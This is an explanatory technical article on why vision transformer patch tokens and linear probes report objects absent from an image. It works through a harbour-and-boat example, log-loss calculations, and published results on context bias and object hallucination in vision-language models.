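# Decoding absent objects from scene context in vision encoders

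## Patch tokens, probes and the two ways an object can be read where it is not shown

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), which other programs use to classify the image or answer questions about it. The standard type today, the vision transformer, holds one vector for each small square of the image. Researchers can use a simple classifier to test a vector for a particular object, and the test is sometimes positive for an object that is not in the image, such as a boat where there is only water. One cause is co-occurrence, since boats and water tend to appear in the same images. This matters in practice because vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, receive the image through these vectors and sometimes report objects that are not there, an error called object hallucination.

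Two photographs of a harbour might differ only in that the first shows a fishing boat at the quay on the right and the second shows an empty berth there. The lower left corner shows open water in both.

### From pixels to patch tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from text processing, directly to images. Their model first cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. An encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide therefore cuts the harbour into 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned matrix converts these into a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in the size called ViT-Large), and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result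 is a patch token, the vector that the transformer holds for one square of the image at a given layer.

At this point the token for the corner of open water depends only on the pixels in that corner and on its position. The layers that follow change this. ViT-Large has 24 of them, and each consists of a self-attention step and a small feed-forward network. In self-attention, every token produces three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer compares the query of patch i with the keys of all tokens, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted values to the token. In simplified form:

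h_i ← h_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here h_i is the token of patch i, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and a_ij is the weight that patch i gives to token j. The real network runs several such operations in parallel. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that self-attention is global, while the feed-forward part is local, and *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes attention as the only mechanism by which tokens interact. Any information the water token carries about the quay or the boat therefore came through attention. A single layer is enough, since each patch can draw on all the others from the first layer.

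The sequence also contains a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. Its starting value is the same for every image, and it gathers information from the patches layer by layer. A final matrix, the classification head, converts its last state into a score for each class. Training corrects the network based only on these scores, so it does not require the token for a water patch to represent water.

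### The path into a language model

LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a widely studied open vision-language model with a simple design. It joins an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions, and it outputs a grid of patch tokens, Z. The projector, which is a single matrix W in the first LLaVA, converts these into image tokens, the columns of H = W · Z. Each image token has the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, reads the image tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

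Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, keeps this design but replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and raises the image resolution to 336 pixels (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). *Imp* (2024), which builds on the same architecture, reports that this produces 576 visual features, the 24 by 24 grid from the example above. The corner of open water therefore has its own image token in the language model's input.

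The first LLaVA keeps its vision encoder frozen through both stages of training. The first stage trains only the projector, and the second trains the projector and the language model together. Training on conversations can therefore change how much weight the language model gives to a trace of an absent object, such as "boat" in a water token, but it cannot remove the trace from the encoder.

### Reading a boat from a vector

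The usual instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors for many images at one layer, attaches a label to each (boat or no boat), and fits a linear classifier:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The vector h is the patch token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w · h, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A total score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Only w and b change during fitting.

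Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, that the result depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. A flexible probe may memorise its examples. One check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe can still learn them. Linear probes tend to show a larger gap in accuracy between real and shuffled labels than more complex probes do, which is a good reason to prefer them.

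The choice of label matters even more for absent objects. An image-level label records that a boat is somewhere in the image, while a patch-level label records which patch shows it. Probing studies use both. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) trained a separate probe (a small non-linear network) for each token position to predict facts about the whole image, such as its most common object. The study of object binding tested a local property, whether two given patches belong to the same object.

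In the harbour example, the two labels differ only on scene-context patches, which show the boat's usual surroundings but none of the boat. The corner of open water is one such patch. When the boat is at the quay, the image-level label for this patch is "boat" and the patch-level label is "no boat". A high p on the water is then correct for a probe trained on image-level labels but a mistake for one trained on patch-level labels.

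Patch decoding does without a trained probe. It scores the patch token with parts that the model already has, in one of two forms.

The first form uses the classification head. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) multiplied patch tokens from every layer by the head's matrix E, so that E · h gives a score for each of the model's classes. They call each row of E a class prototype. The head gave sensible results on patches, although it had previously been used only on the last state of the class token. In the last layer, the correct class scored highest for between 52 and 90 percent of patch tokens across the seven model variants tested.

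The second form applies to CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, explains how to classify a whole image: pass phrases such as "a photo of a boat" through the text encoder, take the cosine similarity between each text embedding and the image embedding, and convert the scaled similarities into probabilities with a softmax. The text embeddings in effect act as the weights of a linear classifier. In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) applied this method to single patches. The patch outputs of the final attention layer work badly unmodified, because CLIP's training used only the query that produces the image-wide summary. Zhou and colleagues therefore dropped that layer's queries and keys, passed each patch's value vector through the remaining linear step, and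 compared the result with the text embeddings. This produced usable maps of where objects are, with no further training.

A softmax scores each phrase relative to the others on the list. If the list has "boat", "car" and "dog" but not "water", a patch of open water still has to match one of the three, probably "boat". A probe for boats gives a probability without using a list. The logit lens applies the same idea of matching against words to language models, by multiplying a hidden state by the matrix that normally produces the output words.

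### Broadcast information and context inference

Suppose a probe outputs "boat" for the corner of open water. In the first photograph, where the boat is at the quay, this output has two possible sources.

One source is the boat in the image. The patches on the right show its hull and wheelhouse, their tokens come to encode a boat, and attention carries some of that information to patches on the other side. Broadcast information is information about an object in the image that attention carries to patches that do not show it.

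The second way to read an object that is not shown is context inference. Water, a quay and mooring posts usually appear with boats, so a classifier trained on images that contain them together can predict "boat" for a harbour from the surroundings alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, under certain conditions, a linear probe gives weight to features that correlate with a concept even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

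In the second photograph there is no boat for attention to carry, and only context inference remains. (A buoy that the encoder takes for a small hull would also produce a false reading, but that is an ordinary recognition error and belongs to neither source.)

| Patch | Image-level label | Patch-level label | Possible source of a "boat" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, boat at the quay | boat | boat | the patch's own pixels, possibly with help from the rest of the image |
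| Open water, boat at the quay | boat | no boat | broadcast information, context inference, or both |
| Open water, empty berth | no boat | no boat | context inference |

The middle row is the easiest to misinterpret. The probe returns a single score, with no indication of which contribution produced it or whether both did. High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't resolve this, because if most harbours in the test set have boats in them, a probe that recognises harbours will get most of them right.

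Blocking attention would not reliably separate broadcast information from context inference, because broadcast requires attention and context inference can use it too. The water token may combine evidence of a quay on one side of the picture with evidence of mooring posts on the other, and the result may look like "boat" although no patch shows one. Removing the boat and leaving its surroundings in place is a cleaner comparison.

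Vilas and colleagues found class readings on patches that show only background. They suggested that these patches might have drawn the information from the object's patches, or that the class prototype might itself include the usual context of the class. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, emphasize the first explanation. They argue that training on whole-image labels with unrestricted attention spreads the meaning of the foreground into the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, likewise found that some tokens in uninformative background areas hold information about the whole image. The work of Zhou and colleagues fits the second explanation, since they count the co-occurrence of objects among the things that CLIP's features capture and consider it useful for labelling images. The two explanations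 are compatible, and both may well apply to a given encoder.

### What is readable and what the model uses

A positive reading from either source shows that the information is available in the vector, but does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the fact that researchers train the probe on a separate task, after the model has finished training. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on data where a certain property never varied, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's vectors.

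Vilas and colleagues tested whether linear probes pick out the tokens a vision transformer relies on to classify an image. They trained probes at every token position and layer of one model, then removed image tokens in order of probe score and measured the effect on classification. In some inner layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the model's own head. But their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

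A failed linear probe is somewhat easier to interpret than a successful one. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a failure at least indicates that the information is not linearly decodable, whereas a successful probe may rely on features that the model ignores or uses for something unrelated.

Patch decoding is closer to the model's own workings than a probe is, because it uses the model's own weights, but it still doesn't show that the model uses what is decoded. In a classifier of the original vision transformer design, the head takes only the class token as input, so the patch tokens from the last layer have no effect on the answer, even though "boat" can be decoded from them. In LLaVA, the projector passes on the patch tokens, so a trace of "boat" in the token for a patch of water does reach the language model, which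 may or may not use it.

Finding out requires intervening on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes a common way to do this, which is to add a multiple of some direction, such as the probe's own w, to the vector while the model is running and see whether the output shifts. If pushing the image tokens of the empty harbour away from "boat" makes the model stop mentioning a boat, that is evidence that the direction influences the answer. It is not a full explanation, because the same push can disturb other features.

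## How a probe learns to read an object from its surroundings

A linear probe can give the empty berth a high probability of "boat" even if all its training labels were correct. The cause is the loss that researchers minimise when they fit the probe, as a short calculation shows.

### What log loss rewards

The usual choice is log loss. For one example with the label y (1 for "boat", 0 for "no boat") and the predicted probability p, it is

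loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

The loss is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. If a fraction q of the training examples that share a vector h have the label "boat", their average loss is −[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = q. The ideal output is therefore P(boat | h), the frequency of boats among examples with that vector. A linear probe has the same target but may not reach it exactly, because its score must be a weighted sum of the entries of h.

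Bayes' rule divides this target into two parts:

log [P(boat | h) / P(no boat | h)] = log [P(boat) / P(no boat)] + log [P(h | boat) / P(h | no boat)]

The left side, the log-odds, corresponds to the probe's score w · h + b. The prior log-odds on the right depend only on how common boats are in the training set. The last term, the log likelihood ratio, compares how often the vector h occurs with a boat and without one. It compares only these frequencies, whether h encodes a hull or only water. If water is more common in images with boats than in images without them, the ratio is above one and water raises the score.

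In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call the body of a car a causal cue for the label "car" and a highway in the background a spurious one. They note that ordinary training does not stop a model from using spurious cues alone, and that such a model can still be highly accurate on test images from the same source.

### A worked example with 1,000 images

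Imagine a training set with these counts:

| | Boat | No boat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No water | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

Suppose the vector encodes only whether the image contains water, with h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. The prior log-odds of a boat are log(148/852) = −1.75. Water appears in 94.6 percent of the images with a boat and 7.0 percent of those without one, a likelihood ratio of about 13.4, whose logarithm is 2.60. Adding this to the prior gives log-odds of 0.85, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70. For an image without water, the same steps give log-odds of about −4.6 and a probability of 0.01. These probabilities match the frequencies in the table, where boats appear in 140 of the 200 images with water and 8 of the 800 without. A probe with w = 5.44 and b = −4.60 produces them.

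At a threshold of 0.5, this probe predicts "boat" for all 200 water images and "no boat" for the other 800. It is correct on 140 + 792 = 932 images, or 93.2 percent, and detects 140 of the 148 boats, or 94.6 percent. (Always predicting "no boat" would be correct on 85.2 percent.) But it is wrong on all 60 images of water without a boat, the only images in the set that show the usual surroundings without the object. These images hardly affect the accuracy because they are only 6 percent of the set. Averaging the accuracy on images with boats and the accuracy on images without them gives 93.8 percent, which also hides the problem.

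A test set of only water images, half of them with boats, does expose it. The probe outputs 0.70 for every image, so it scores 50 percent at any threshold. Its average log loss is 0.78, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always outputting 0.5.

Real patch tokens encode more than water. Suppose that the vector also contains a hull signal, which is present in 90 percent of images with a boat and 5 percent of images without one, whether or not there is water. The ideal outputs are then as follows:

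| | Hull signal | No hull signal |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| No water | 0.15 | 0.001 |

The probe now usually gives an empty harbour 0.20, which is below the threshold but almost 200 times the value for an ordinary street. It gives a boat on a trailer with a clear hull signal only 0.15, so it misses the boat. The weight on water therefore causes both false readings of boats in harbours and missed boats on land. A better hull signal reduces both errors, although Kumar and colleagues' proof suggests that a linear probe may still keep some weight on water.

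### Labels for images and labels for patches

So far, each vector has represented a whole image. To train a probe on patch tokens with image-level labels, researchers copy the image's label to every patch. Suppose that each of the 200 water images in the example has 300 patches of open water, for a total of 60,000. Of these, 42,000 have the label "boat" because there is a boat elsewhere in the image, so the ideal output for plain water is again 0.70. This is a sound estimate of the chance that the image contains a boat, but not of the chance that the patch does.

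Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* that image classifiers' bias towards context gets worse when training uses only image-level labels and no annotations of where each object is.

With patch-level labels, all 60,000 patches of open water count as "no boat", so the ideal output for a token that encodes only the water in its own square is 0. The scene still has an influence, because attention also gives each token information about the rest of the image. Part of a boat appears in 4.9 percent of patches in the water images (5,600 of 115,200) and 0.07 percent of patches in the other images (320 of 460,800). A token that encodes only that the image contains water therefore has an ideal output 70 times that of a token from a dry scene.

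A probability of 4.9 percent is far below any normal threshold, but it matters when a patch is ambiguous. If a dark, blurred shape is 30 times as common on boats as elsewhere, the ideal output for it is 0.61 in a water image and 0.02 in a street image. Patch-level labels should therefore prevent most false readings on plain water, but help much less on buoys, posts and shadows.

### Associations in the probe and in the encoder

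A probe can report "boat" for an image of open water with no boat in it because of how the probe was trained. The encoder may represent water and boats along separate directions of its vector space, while the probe learns to give weight to both. A probe with different weights could ignore the water. Pre-training may also have moved the encoder's vectors for water towards those for boats. This second case matters more in practice, since a vision-language model like LLaVA receives the encoder's tokens and never uses the probe.

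Patch decoding is one way to tell these cases apart. It trains no new weights, so a high score for "boat" on open water cannot come from a probe's training set. The pre-trained model must already contain the association, but it may be in the classification head or the text embedding for "boat" rather than in the patch token, much as Vilas and colleagues suggested for class prototypes.

As another check, we can train the probe on data in which object and scene are uncorrelated. In the example, we can discard images until half of those with water and half of those without it have a boat. Water then appears equally often with and without boats, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A probe on the water-only vector outputs 0.5 for every image, correctly showing that the vector contains nothing about boats except the water. If a probe on real patch tokens keeps an accuracy well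 above 50 percent on balanced data, the tokens contain something more specific than the presence of water.

Balancing discards most of the data. The example shrinks from 1,000 images to 136, made up of 60 + 60 water images and 8 + 8 others. Weighting the images instead would keep them all, but each of the eight boats on land would have to count 99 times. Balancing also removes only the cue that the researcher has thought of, so quays and mooring posts would still predict boats.

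Control tasks, such as the shuffled-label check for memorisation that Belinkov describes, are of little use here because shuffling also breaks the link between water and the label "boat". In the example, a probe trained on shuffled labels would output about 0.15 everywhere and reach 85.2 percent accuracy, against 93.2 percent with the real labels. The water probe passes the check because it has memorised nothing, even though it has learned to predict the label from the water instead of from the boat.

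Some direct evidence suggests that encoders acquire such associations before anyone trains a probe. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) studied encoders that learn without labels. Many methods for training such encoders take two random crops of a photograph and train the network to give them similar vectors. Aubret et al. estimate that, with standard settings, about 15 percent of pairs differ in content, for example a mug in one crop and food in the other. Training on these pairs may bring the vectors for mugs and food closer together.

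To test this, Aubret and colleagues gave the models pictures of single objects with the background removed, so the input had no context. They averaged the vectors for each category, measured how similar the categories were to each other, and compared these similarities with how often the objects appear together in photographs. For the comparison they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, and 53 categories from the photo collection COCO, tau was 0.09 in the encoder and 0.33 in the projection head, a small network added on top of the encoder during pre-training and unrelated to LLaVA's projector. With 1,002 categories from another collection, LVIS, the values were much closer, at 0.40 in the encoder and 0.43 in the projection head.

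Users normally discard the projection head after pre-training and keep the encoder, so the encoder's lower values are the ones that matter for probes. These values are still above zero in all the models and datasets tested. However, objects that appear together often look alike too. Forks, knives and spoons would have similar vectors even if no photograph had ever shown them together. The results also come from self-supervised encoders, so they provide little evidence about CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

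### Boats without water and skis without people

The boat example appears in earlier computer vision research. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises many local measurements of an image in one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. This last step closely resembles a linear probe trained on image-level labels.

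To see which parts of an image each classifier relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score back through the classifier and divides it among the pixels, so that the relevance values R of all pixels add up to the score. They then computed an outside-inside ratio:

μ = (mean R of pixels outside the object's bounding box) / (mean R of pixels inside it)

Only pixels with positive relevance count. If their average relevance is 0.02 outside the box and 0.01 inside, μ is 2, so the background contributes more per pixel than the object.

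For most classes, the ratio was much lower for the neural network than for the Fisher-vector classifier. "Boat" was among the classes where the Fisher-vector classifier depended most on context. It based its "boat" decisions mainly on water in the lower part of the image, and boats below the horizon even received negative relevance because they covered some of the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested an image of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher-vector classifier predicted "aeroplane", while the network found positive evidence in the outline of the wreck. The standard benchmark gave little sign of this problem, since the Fisher-vector classifier had an average precision of 70.9 percent on boats, well above its mean of 60.0 percent over all classes. The network reached 77.2 percent on boats.

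The paper attributes the difference to the classifiers' features and training data. The Fisher-vector classifier computes separate features for different regions of the image, which makes it easy to learn that water at the bottom predicts a boat. It was also trained on PASCAL VOC, which is small and not very diverse, whereas the network had already learned from many more images. The network's ratio was still relatively high for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often share a room. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers needed different rules for distributing relevance. The Fisher-vector rule spreads it evenly over small regions, so some relevance from an object's edge may end up outside the box.

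Singh and colleagues measured the same dependence between pairs of categories, using only the outputs. Their bias measure is the average predicted probability of an object b in images that contain both b and z, divided by its average in images that contain b without z. For the water-only probe above, this ratio would be 0.70/0.01 = 70. They applied the measure to COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with 171 categories of objects and materials, where skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in only 29.

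They selected the 20 most biased pairs and tested several remedies. The scores are mean average precision in percent on two test sets, one in which the object always appears without its usual partner and one in which it always appears with it:

| Training method | Without the partner | With the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Remove images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Ten times the weight on images without the partner | 30.4 | 60.8 |
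| Reduce the overlap of the two objects' activation maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Split the features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

The last method is the paper's main proposal. It divides the features that feed the final layer into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces one half with a running average and trains only the other, which therefore has to represent the skis themselves. All other images train both halves. The method also gives the rare images more weight, by the square root of the imbalance, which would be about 8.7 for skis.

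Feature splitting raises average precision by 4.3 points where the partner is absent and lowers it by 0.2 where the partner is present. Simple weighting raises the first score by 5.9 points but lowers the second by 5.4. Deleting the images that show both objects, the crudest form of decorrelation, lowers the second score by 37.5 points because it removes most of the training data. That drop is the main reason the gap between the two scores nearly closes. The other methods leave a gap of more than 30 points. Average precision also tends to fall when an object is rare in the test set, so the gap does not measure context alone, and comparing methods within a column is safer.

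### The same dependence in current models

It would be reasonable to expect that larger models and datasets have made this problem obsolete. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested five families of current models and found that they have not. To measure how typical a pair of objects is, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] / (−log p(x, y))

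Here p(x, y) is the share of images that contain both x and y. NPMI is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together. (POPE, a test for object hallucination, also uses co-occurrence to choose some of the objects it asks about.) Boats and water in the 1,000-image example have an NPMI of 0.79, far above the median of about 0.2 for pairs in the study's benchmark, so the example exaggerates the effect most pairs would have on a probe.

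For each object, Gairola and colleagues collected one set of COCO photographs that show it with at least one of its most typical partners and none of its least typical ones, and a second set that shows it with at least one of its least typical partners and none of its most typical ones. Every model family performed worse on the second set. The gap ranged from 5.4 percentage points for a specialised object detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A linear probe on DINOv3, a successor of DINO, had a gap of 8.6 points. The metrics differ between families, so these gaps can't be used to rank them. Part of the gap depends on how one defines "typical". When the researchers took the co-occurrence statistics from another dataset, Objects365, the gaps of the models they retested shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared.

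Natural photographs contain few truly unusual combinations, so the authors also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes, each with an object and up to five partners. The DINOv3 probe had a gap of 10.8 points with no partners at all, where only the background varied. With four partners it was 37.2. Poor image quality does not explain this. In scenes where the objects never appear together in COCO, human raters named the main object 97.3 percent of the time, against 98.3 percent in scenes where it stood alone. For a fully trained DINOv3 classifier, the rate fell from 98 to 67 percent. (The raters worked with an early version of the scenes.)

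The study's most useful result for the question of probe or encoder comes from an appendix. The authors kept DINOv3 frozen and changed only the images used to train the probe, by pasting additional objects into them. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Probe training data | Synthetic scenes | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Real cut-outs pasted in | 9.2 | 5.7 | 16.6 |
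| Real and generated cut-outs | 8.1 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| The same, with unusual partners favoured | 6.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |

In the last row, an object that never appears with the image's main object is about eight times as likely to be pasted in as one with an NPMI of 0.2. This reduces the gap on the synthetic scenes by three quarters without any change to the encoder, so most of the original gap must have come from what the probe learned. The authors suggest that the remaining 6.0 points reflect associations in the frozen features. The gap disappears when they also train the encoder and add a final stage on generated scenes, which supports this explanation.

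The two columns for real photographs are less conclusive. On Objects365, the best training data reduces the gap only from 18.0 to 15.0 points. Either the encoder contributes much more than the synthetic scenes suggest, or photographs with unusual combinations are harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects. Each row also comes from a single training run. Ordinary random pasting, without a preference for unusual partners, already breaks up many natural combinations and achieves most of the reduction.

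Removing partner objects works less well than changing them. In another experiment, the authors used inpainting to erase one of the two object categories in 35,858 training images, then trained the whole DINOv3 classifier on the result. The gap on synthetic scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and on COCO it rose slightly. They attribute this to training on images where an object often appears alone, which does not prepare the model for objects with unusual partners.

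More pre-training data did not help either. The synthetic gap grew from 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on two billion. It also grew across three generations of DINO, although these differ in their training methods as well as their data. Larger models trained on the same data had smaller gaps. For DINOv3, the gap fell from 28.1 points in the smallest version tested to 19.8 in the largest.

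All the test images in this study contain the object, so the gaps mainly reflect missed objects, like the boat on the trailer, rather than false readings in an empty harbour. In the derivation, the same weight on the surroundings causes both errors, so the results are evidence that false readings also occur, but they don't measure them. Measuring them requires images of the usual surroundings with the object removed.

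### A calibrated forecast and a false statement

An output of 0.70 for an empty harbour is correct as a forecast, though there is some dispute over whether it counts as an error. In the example, 70 percent of the water images contain a boat, so the probe is calibrated, and any other output would have a higher log loss. A probe that ignored the water would discard useful evidence.

People also use an object's surroundings to identify it. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed participants COCO images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to name a marked object. When only the object was visible, participants named 14 percent of the smallest objects correctly. With the whole image, their accuracy was 4.7 times as high, or about 66 percent. For the largest objects, it was only 1.1 times as high. The surroundings evidently help most when the object's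 own pixels provide little information. Few people would call the participants' answers errors just because they relied partly on context.

But in that experiment there was always an object to name, whereas in a picture of an empty harbour a viewer can usually see that there is no boat. The 0.70 is a good forecast for someone who knows only that the picture shows water, but someone who can see the whole picture should give a probability close to zero. A probability can therefore be calibrated with respect to a vector without reflecting most of what is visible. Calibration also depends on the mix of images, so the same 0.70 is no longer calibrated on the test set where half of the water images have boats.

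How much this matters depends on the intended use. For someone searching an archive for photographs that may contain boats, a 70 percent chance is a good reason to open the file. But if the output is reported as a statement that the picture contains a boat, that statement is false for all 60 of the boatless water images, however well calibrated the probability was. When an object may be present but hidden, such as a boat behind the quay wall, the surroundings are legitimate evidence about something the pixels cannot settle. Even then, it would be accurate to report that a boat is likely, but not that one is visible.

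## What patches outside an object contain

The calculations so far assumed that a token for open water can carry information about the rest of the picture, and measurements on trained encoders support this. In one well-studied model, more than half of the patches that show none of the object still indicate its class, and many do so even when the object is left out of the encoder's input.

### Reading an object's class from the background

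To summarise the scores that the classification head gives a patch token, Vilas and colleagues defined a class identifiability score:

r = 1 − k / |C|

Here |C| is the number of classes and k is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, r is 1 if the correct class comes first, 0.99 if ten others score higher, and close to 0 if it comes last. The identifiability rate is the percentage of patch tokens with r = 1. Ranking the classes at random would give a rate of 0.1 percent.

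To tell object patches from background patches, the researchers used five images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with masks showing which pixels belong to the labelled object. Their detailed experiments use ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 12 layers and patches 32 pixels wide. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has only 7 by 7 patches.

In the last layer, the identifiability rate was 60.73 percent over all patches, 71.91 percent for patches on the object and 56.24 percent for scene-context patches. The class becomes identifiable earlier in the object's own patches, and background patches narrow the gap in the deeper layers. This order is consistent with broadcast information, because the network has to recognise an object before it can pass that information to other patches. It is also consistent with context inference, if the network needs several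 layers to combine clues from different parts of the scene.

### Removing the object's tokens

To test whether patches need attention, Vilas and colleagues first set the attention weights between different patch tokens to zero. The identifiability rate fell from 60.73 to 0.12 percent, which is practically chance. Cutting only the attention between patch tokens and the class token left the rate unchanged, so the information does not have to pass through it.

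Blocking attention cannot show whether patches outside an object contain information broadcast from the object or inferred from context, because both may depend on attention. With attention blocked, the object could no longer be decoded even from the patches on it. A network trained with attention may also stop working without it.

Their next experiment is more informative. After adding the position vectors, but before the first layer, they deleted all the tokens of one group and read the other group in the last layer:

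| Patches read | All tokens present | Other group deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Scene context | 56.24% | 38.68% |
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |

The first row matters most because no token that shows the object enters the first layer, so attention has no information about the object to pass on in that layer or any later one. The remaining rate, almost 400 times chance, must come from the surroundings and from what the network learned about them in training. This is context inference, and Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class prototypes in the head have come to include the usual context of their classes.

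The missing 17.56 points can't be taken as the share of broadcast information, because deletion has other effects. Deleting the context lowered the score for the object's patches by 27.21 points, even though the whole object remained. Either those patches depend heavily on their surroundings or the network handles incomplete images poorly, and in the second case some of the loss in the first row is unrelated to broadcast. The two sources can also overlap. A patch of canal may receive "gondola" from the boat's patches in the intact image, while the network may infer it from the canal when the boat is missing. The 38.68 percent therefore measures what context inference can do alone, not how much it contributed while the object was present.

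### Other explanations for the remaining 38.68 percent

The argument depends on deleting the whole object, but the masks may leave parts of it behind. If a patch counts as part of the object only when most of its pixels lie inside the mask, a patch with almost half of its 1,024 pixels on the gondola stays in the input as background. Even a small leftover can matter, because attention can spread its information to every other patch. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which assigns a patch to the object if a single pixel overlaps, and the experimenters can also delete neighbouring patches. Repeating the ViT-B/32 experiment with a wider deleted region would show how much of the remainder comes from the object's edges. Even a perfect mask would leave shadows, reflections and wakes, which reveal the particular object and not just its usual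 setting.

Deleting an object's tokens also leaves a gap with the object's rough shape, because the remaining tokens keep their position vectors. On a 7 by 7 grid, this shape is so coarse that it can hardly identify one class in 1,000, though a long, low gap in the middle of a canal might help. Deleting tokens in the same shape from images of other classes would be a useful control.

The choice of classes probably matters most. Many ImageNet classes are found in one kind of place, and a photograph of a gondola nearly always shows a canal. The score also only reflects how a class ranks against the others, so without the gondola, "gondola" may still rank first for the canal even if there is little evidence for it.

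None of these explanations seems strong enough to account for a rate of nearly 39 percent, so most of it probably comes from context inference. But each of them raises the rate, and a boat missing from an ordinary harbour photograph would probably be harder to decode.

Vilas and colleagues deleted tokens only in ViT-B/32, an older kind of model trained to classify labelled images, and they restrict their conclusions to classifiers. The encoders in vision-language models usually learn from captions, and patch decoding gives very different results in them.

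### Encoders in which the background outscores the object

One might expect a map of patch scores for "boat" to be brightest on the boat. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on dozens of encoders. For an image with an object in the region M, they average the score S for the correct class over the patches inside M and over the patches outside it:

S_obj = mean of S(h_j) over patches j inside M

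S_bg = mean of S(h_j) over patches j outside M

S comes from decoding patches with the classification head for classifiers and the text embeddings for CLIP-type models. A patch belongs to M if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's mask. The aligned share A is the percentage of images with S_obj > S_bg. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if A is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable in between.

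These are some of their results on PartImageNet++, another set of ImageNet photographs with masks:

| Encoder | Trained on | A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 98.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | class labels | 1.4 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images alone, head added later | 94.4 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | images alone, head added later | 63.5 |
| DINOv2-g/14 | images alone, head added later | 75.6 |
| SigLIP-B/32 | captions | 22.5 |
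| CLIP-L/14 | captions | 4.3 |

Most classifiers are aligned, but every caption-trained model tested is inverted. In more than 95 percent of images, CLIP-L/14's average background patch matches the object's name better than its average object patch does. The inversion persists with scale. Across 29 OpenCLIP models, A ranged from 2.0 to 13.8 percent, and for a given architecture it tended to fall with more data and longer training.

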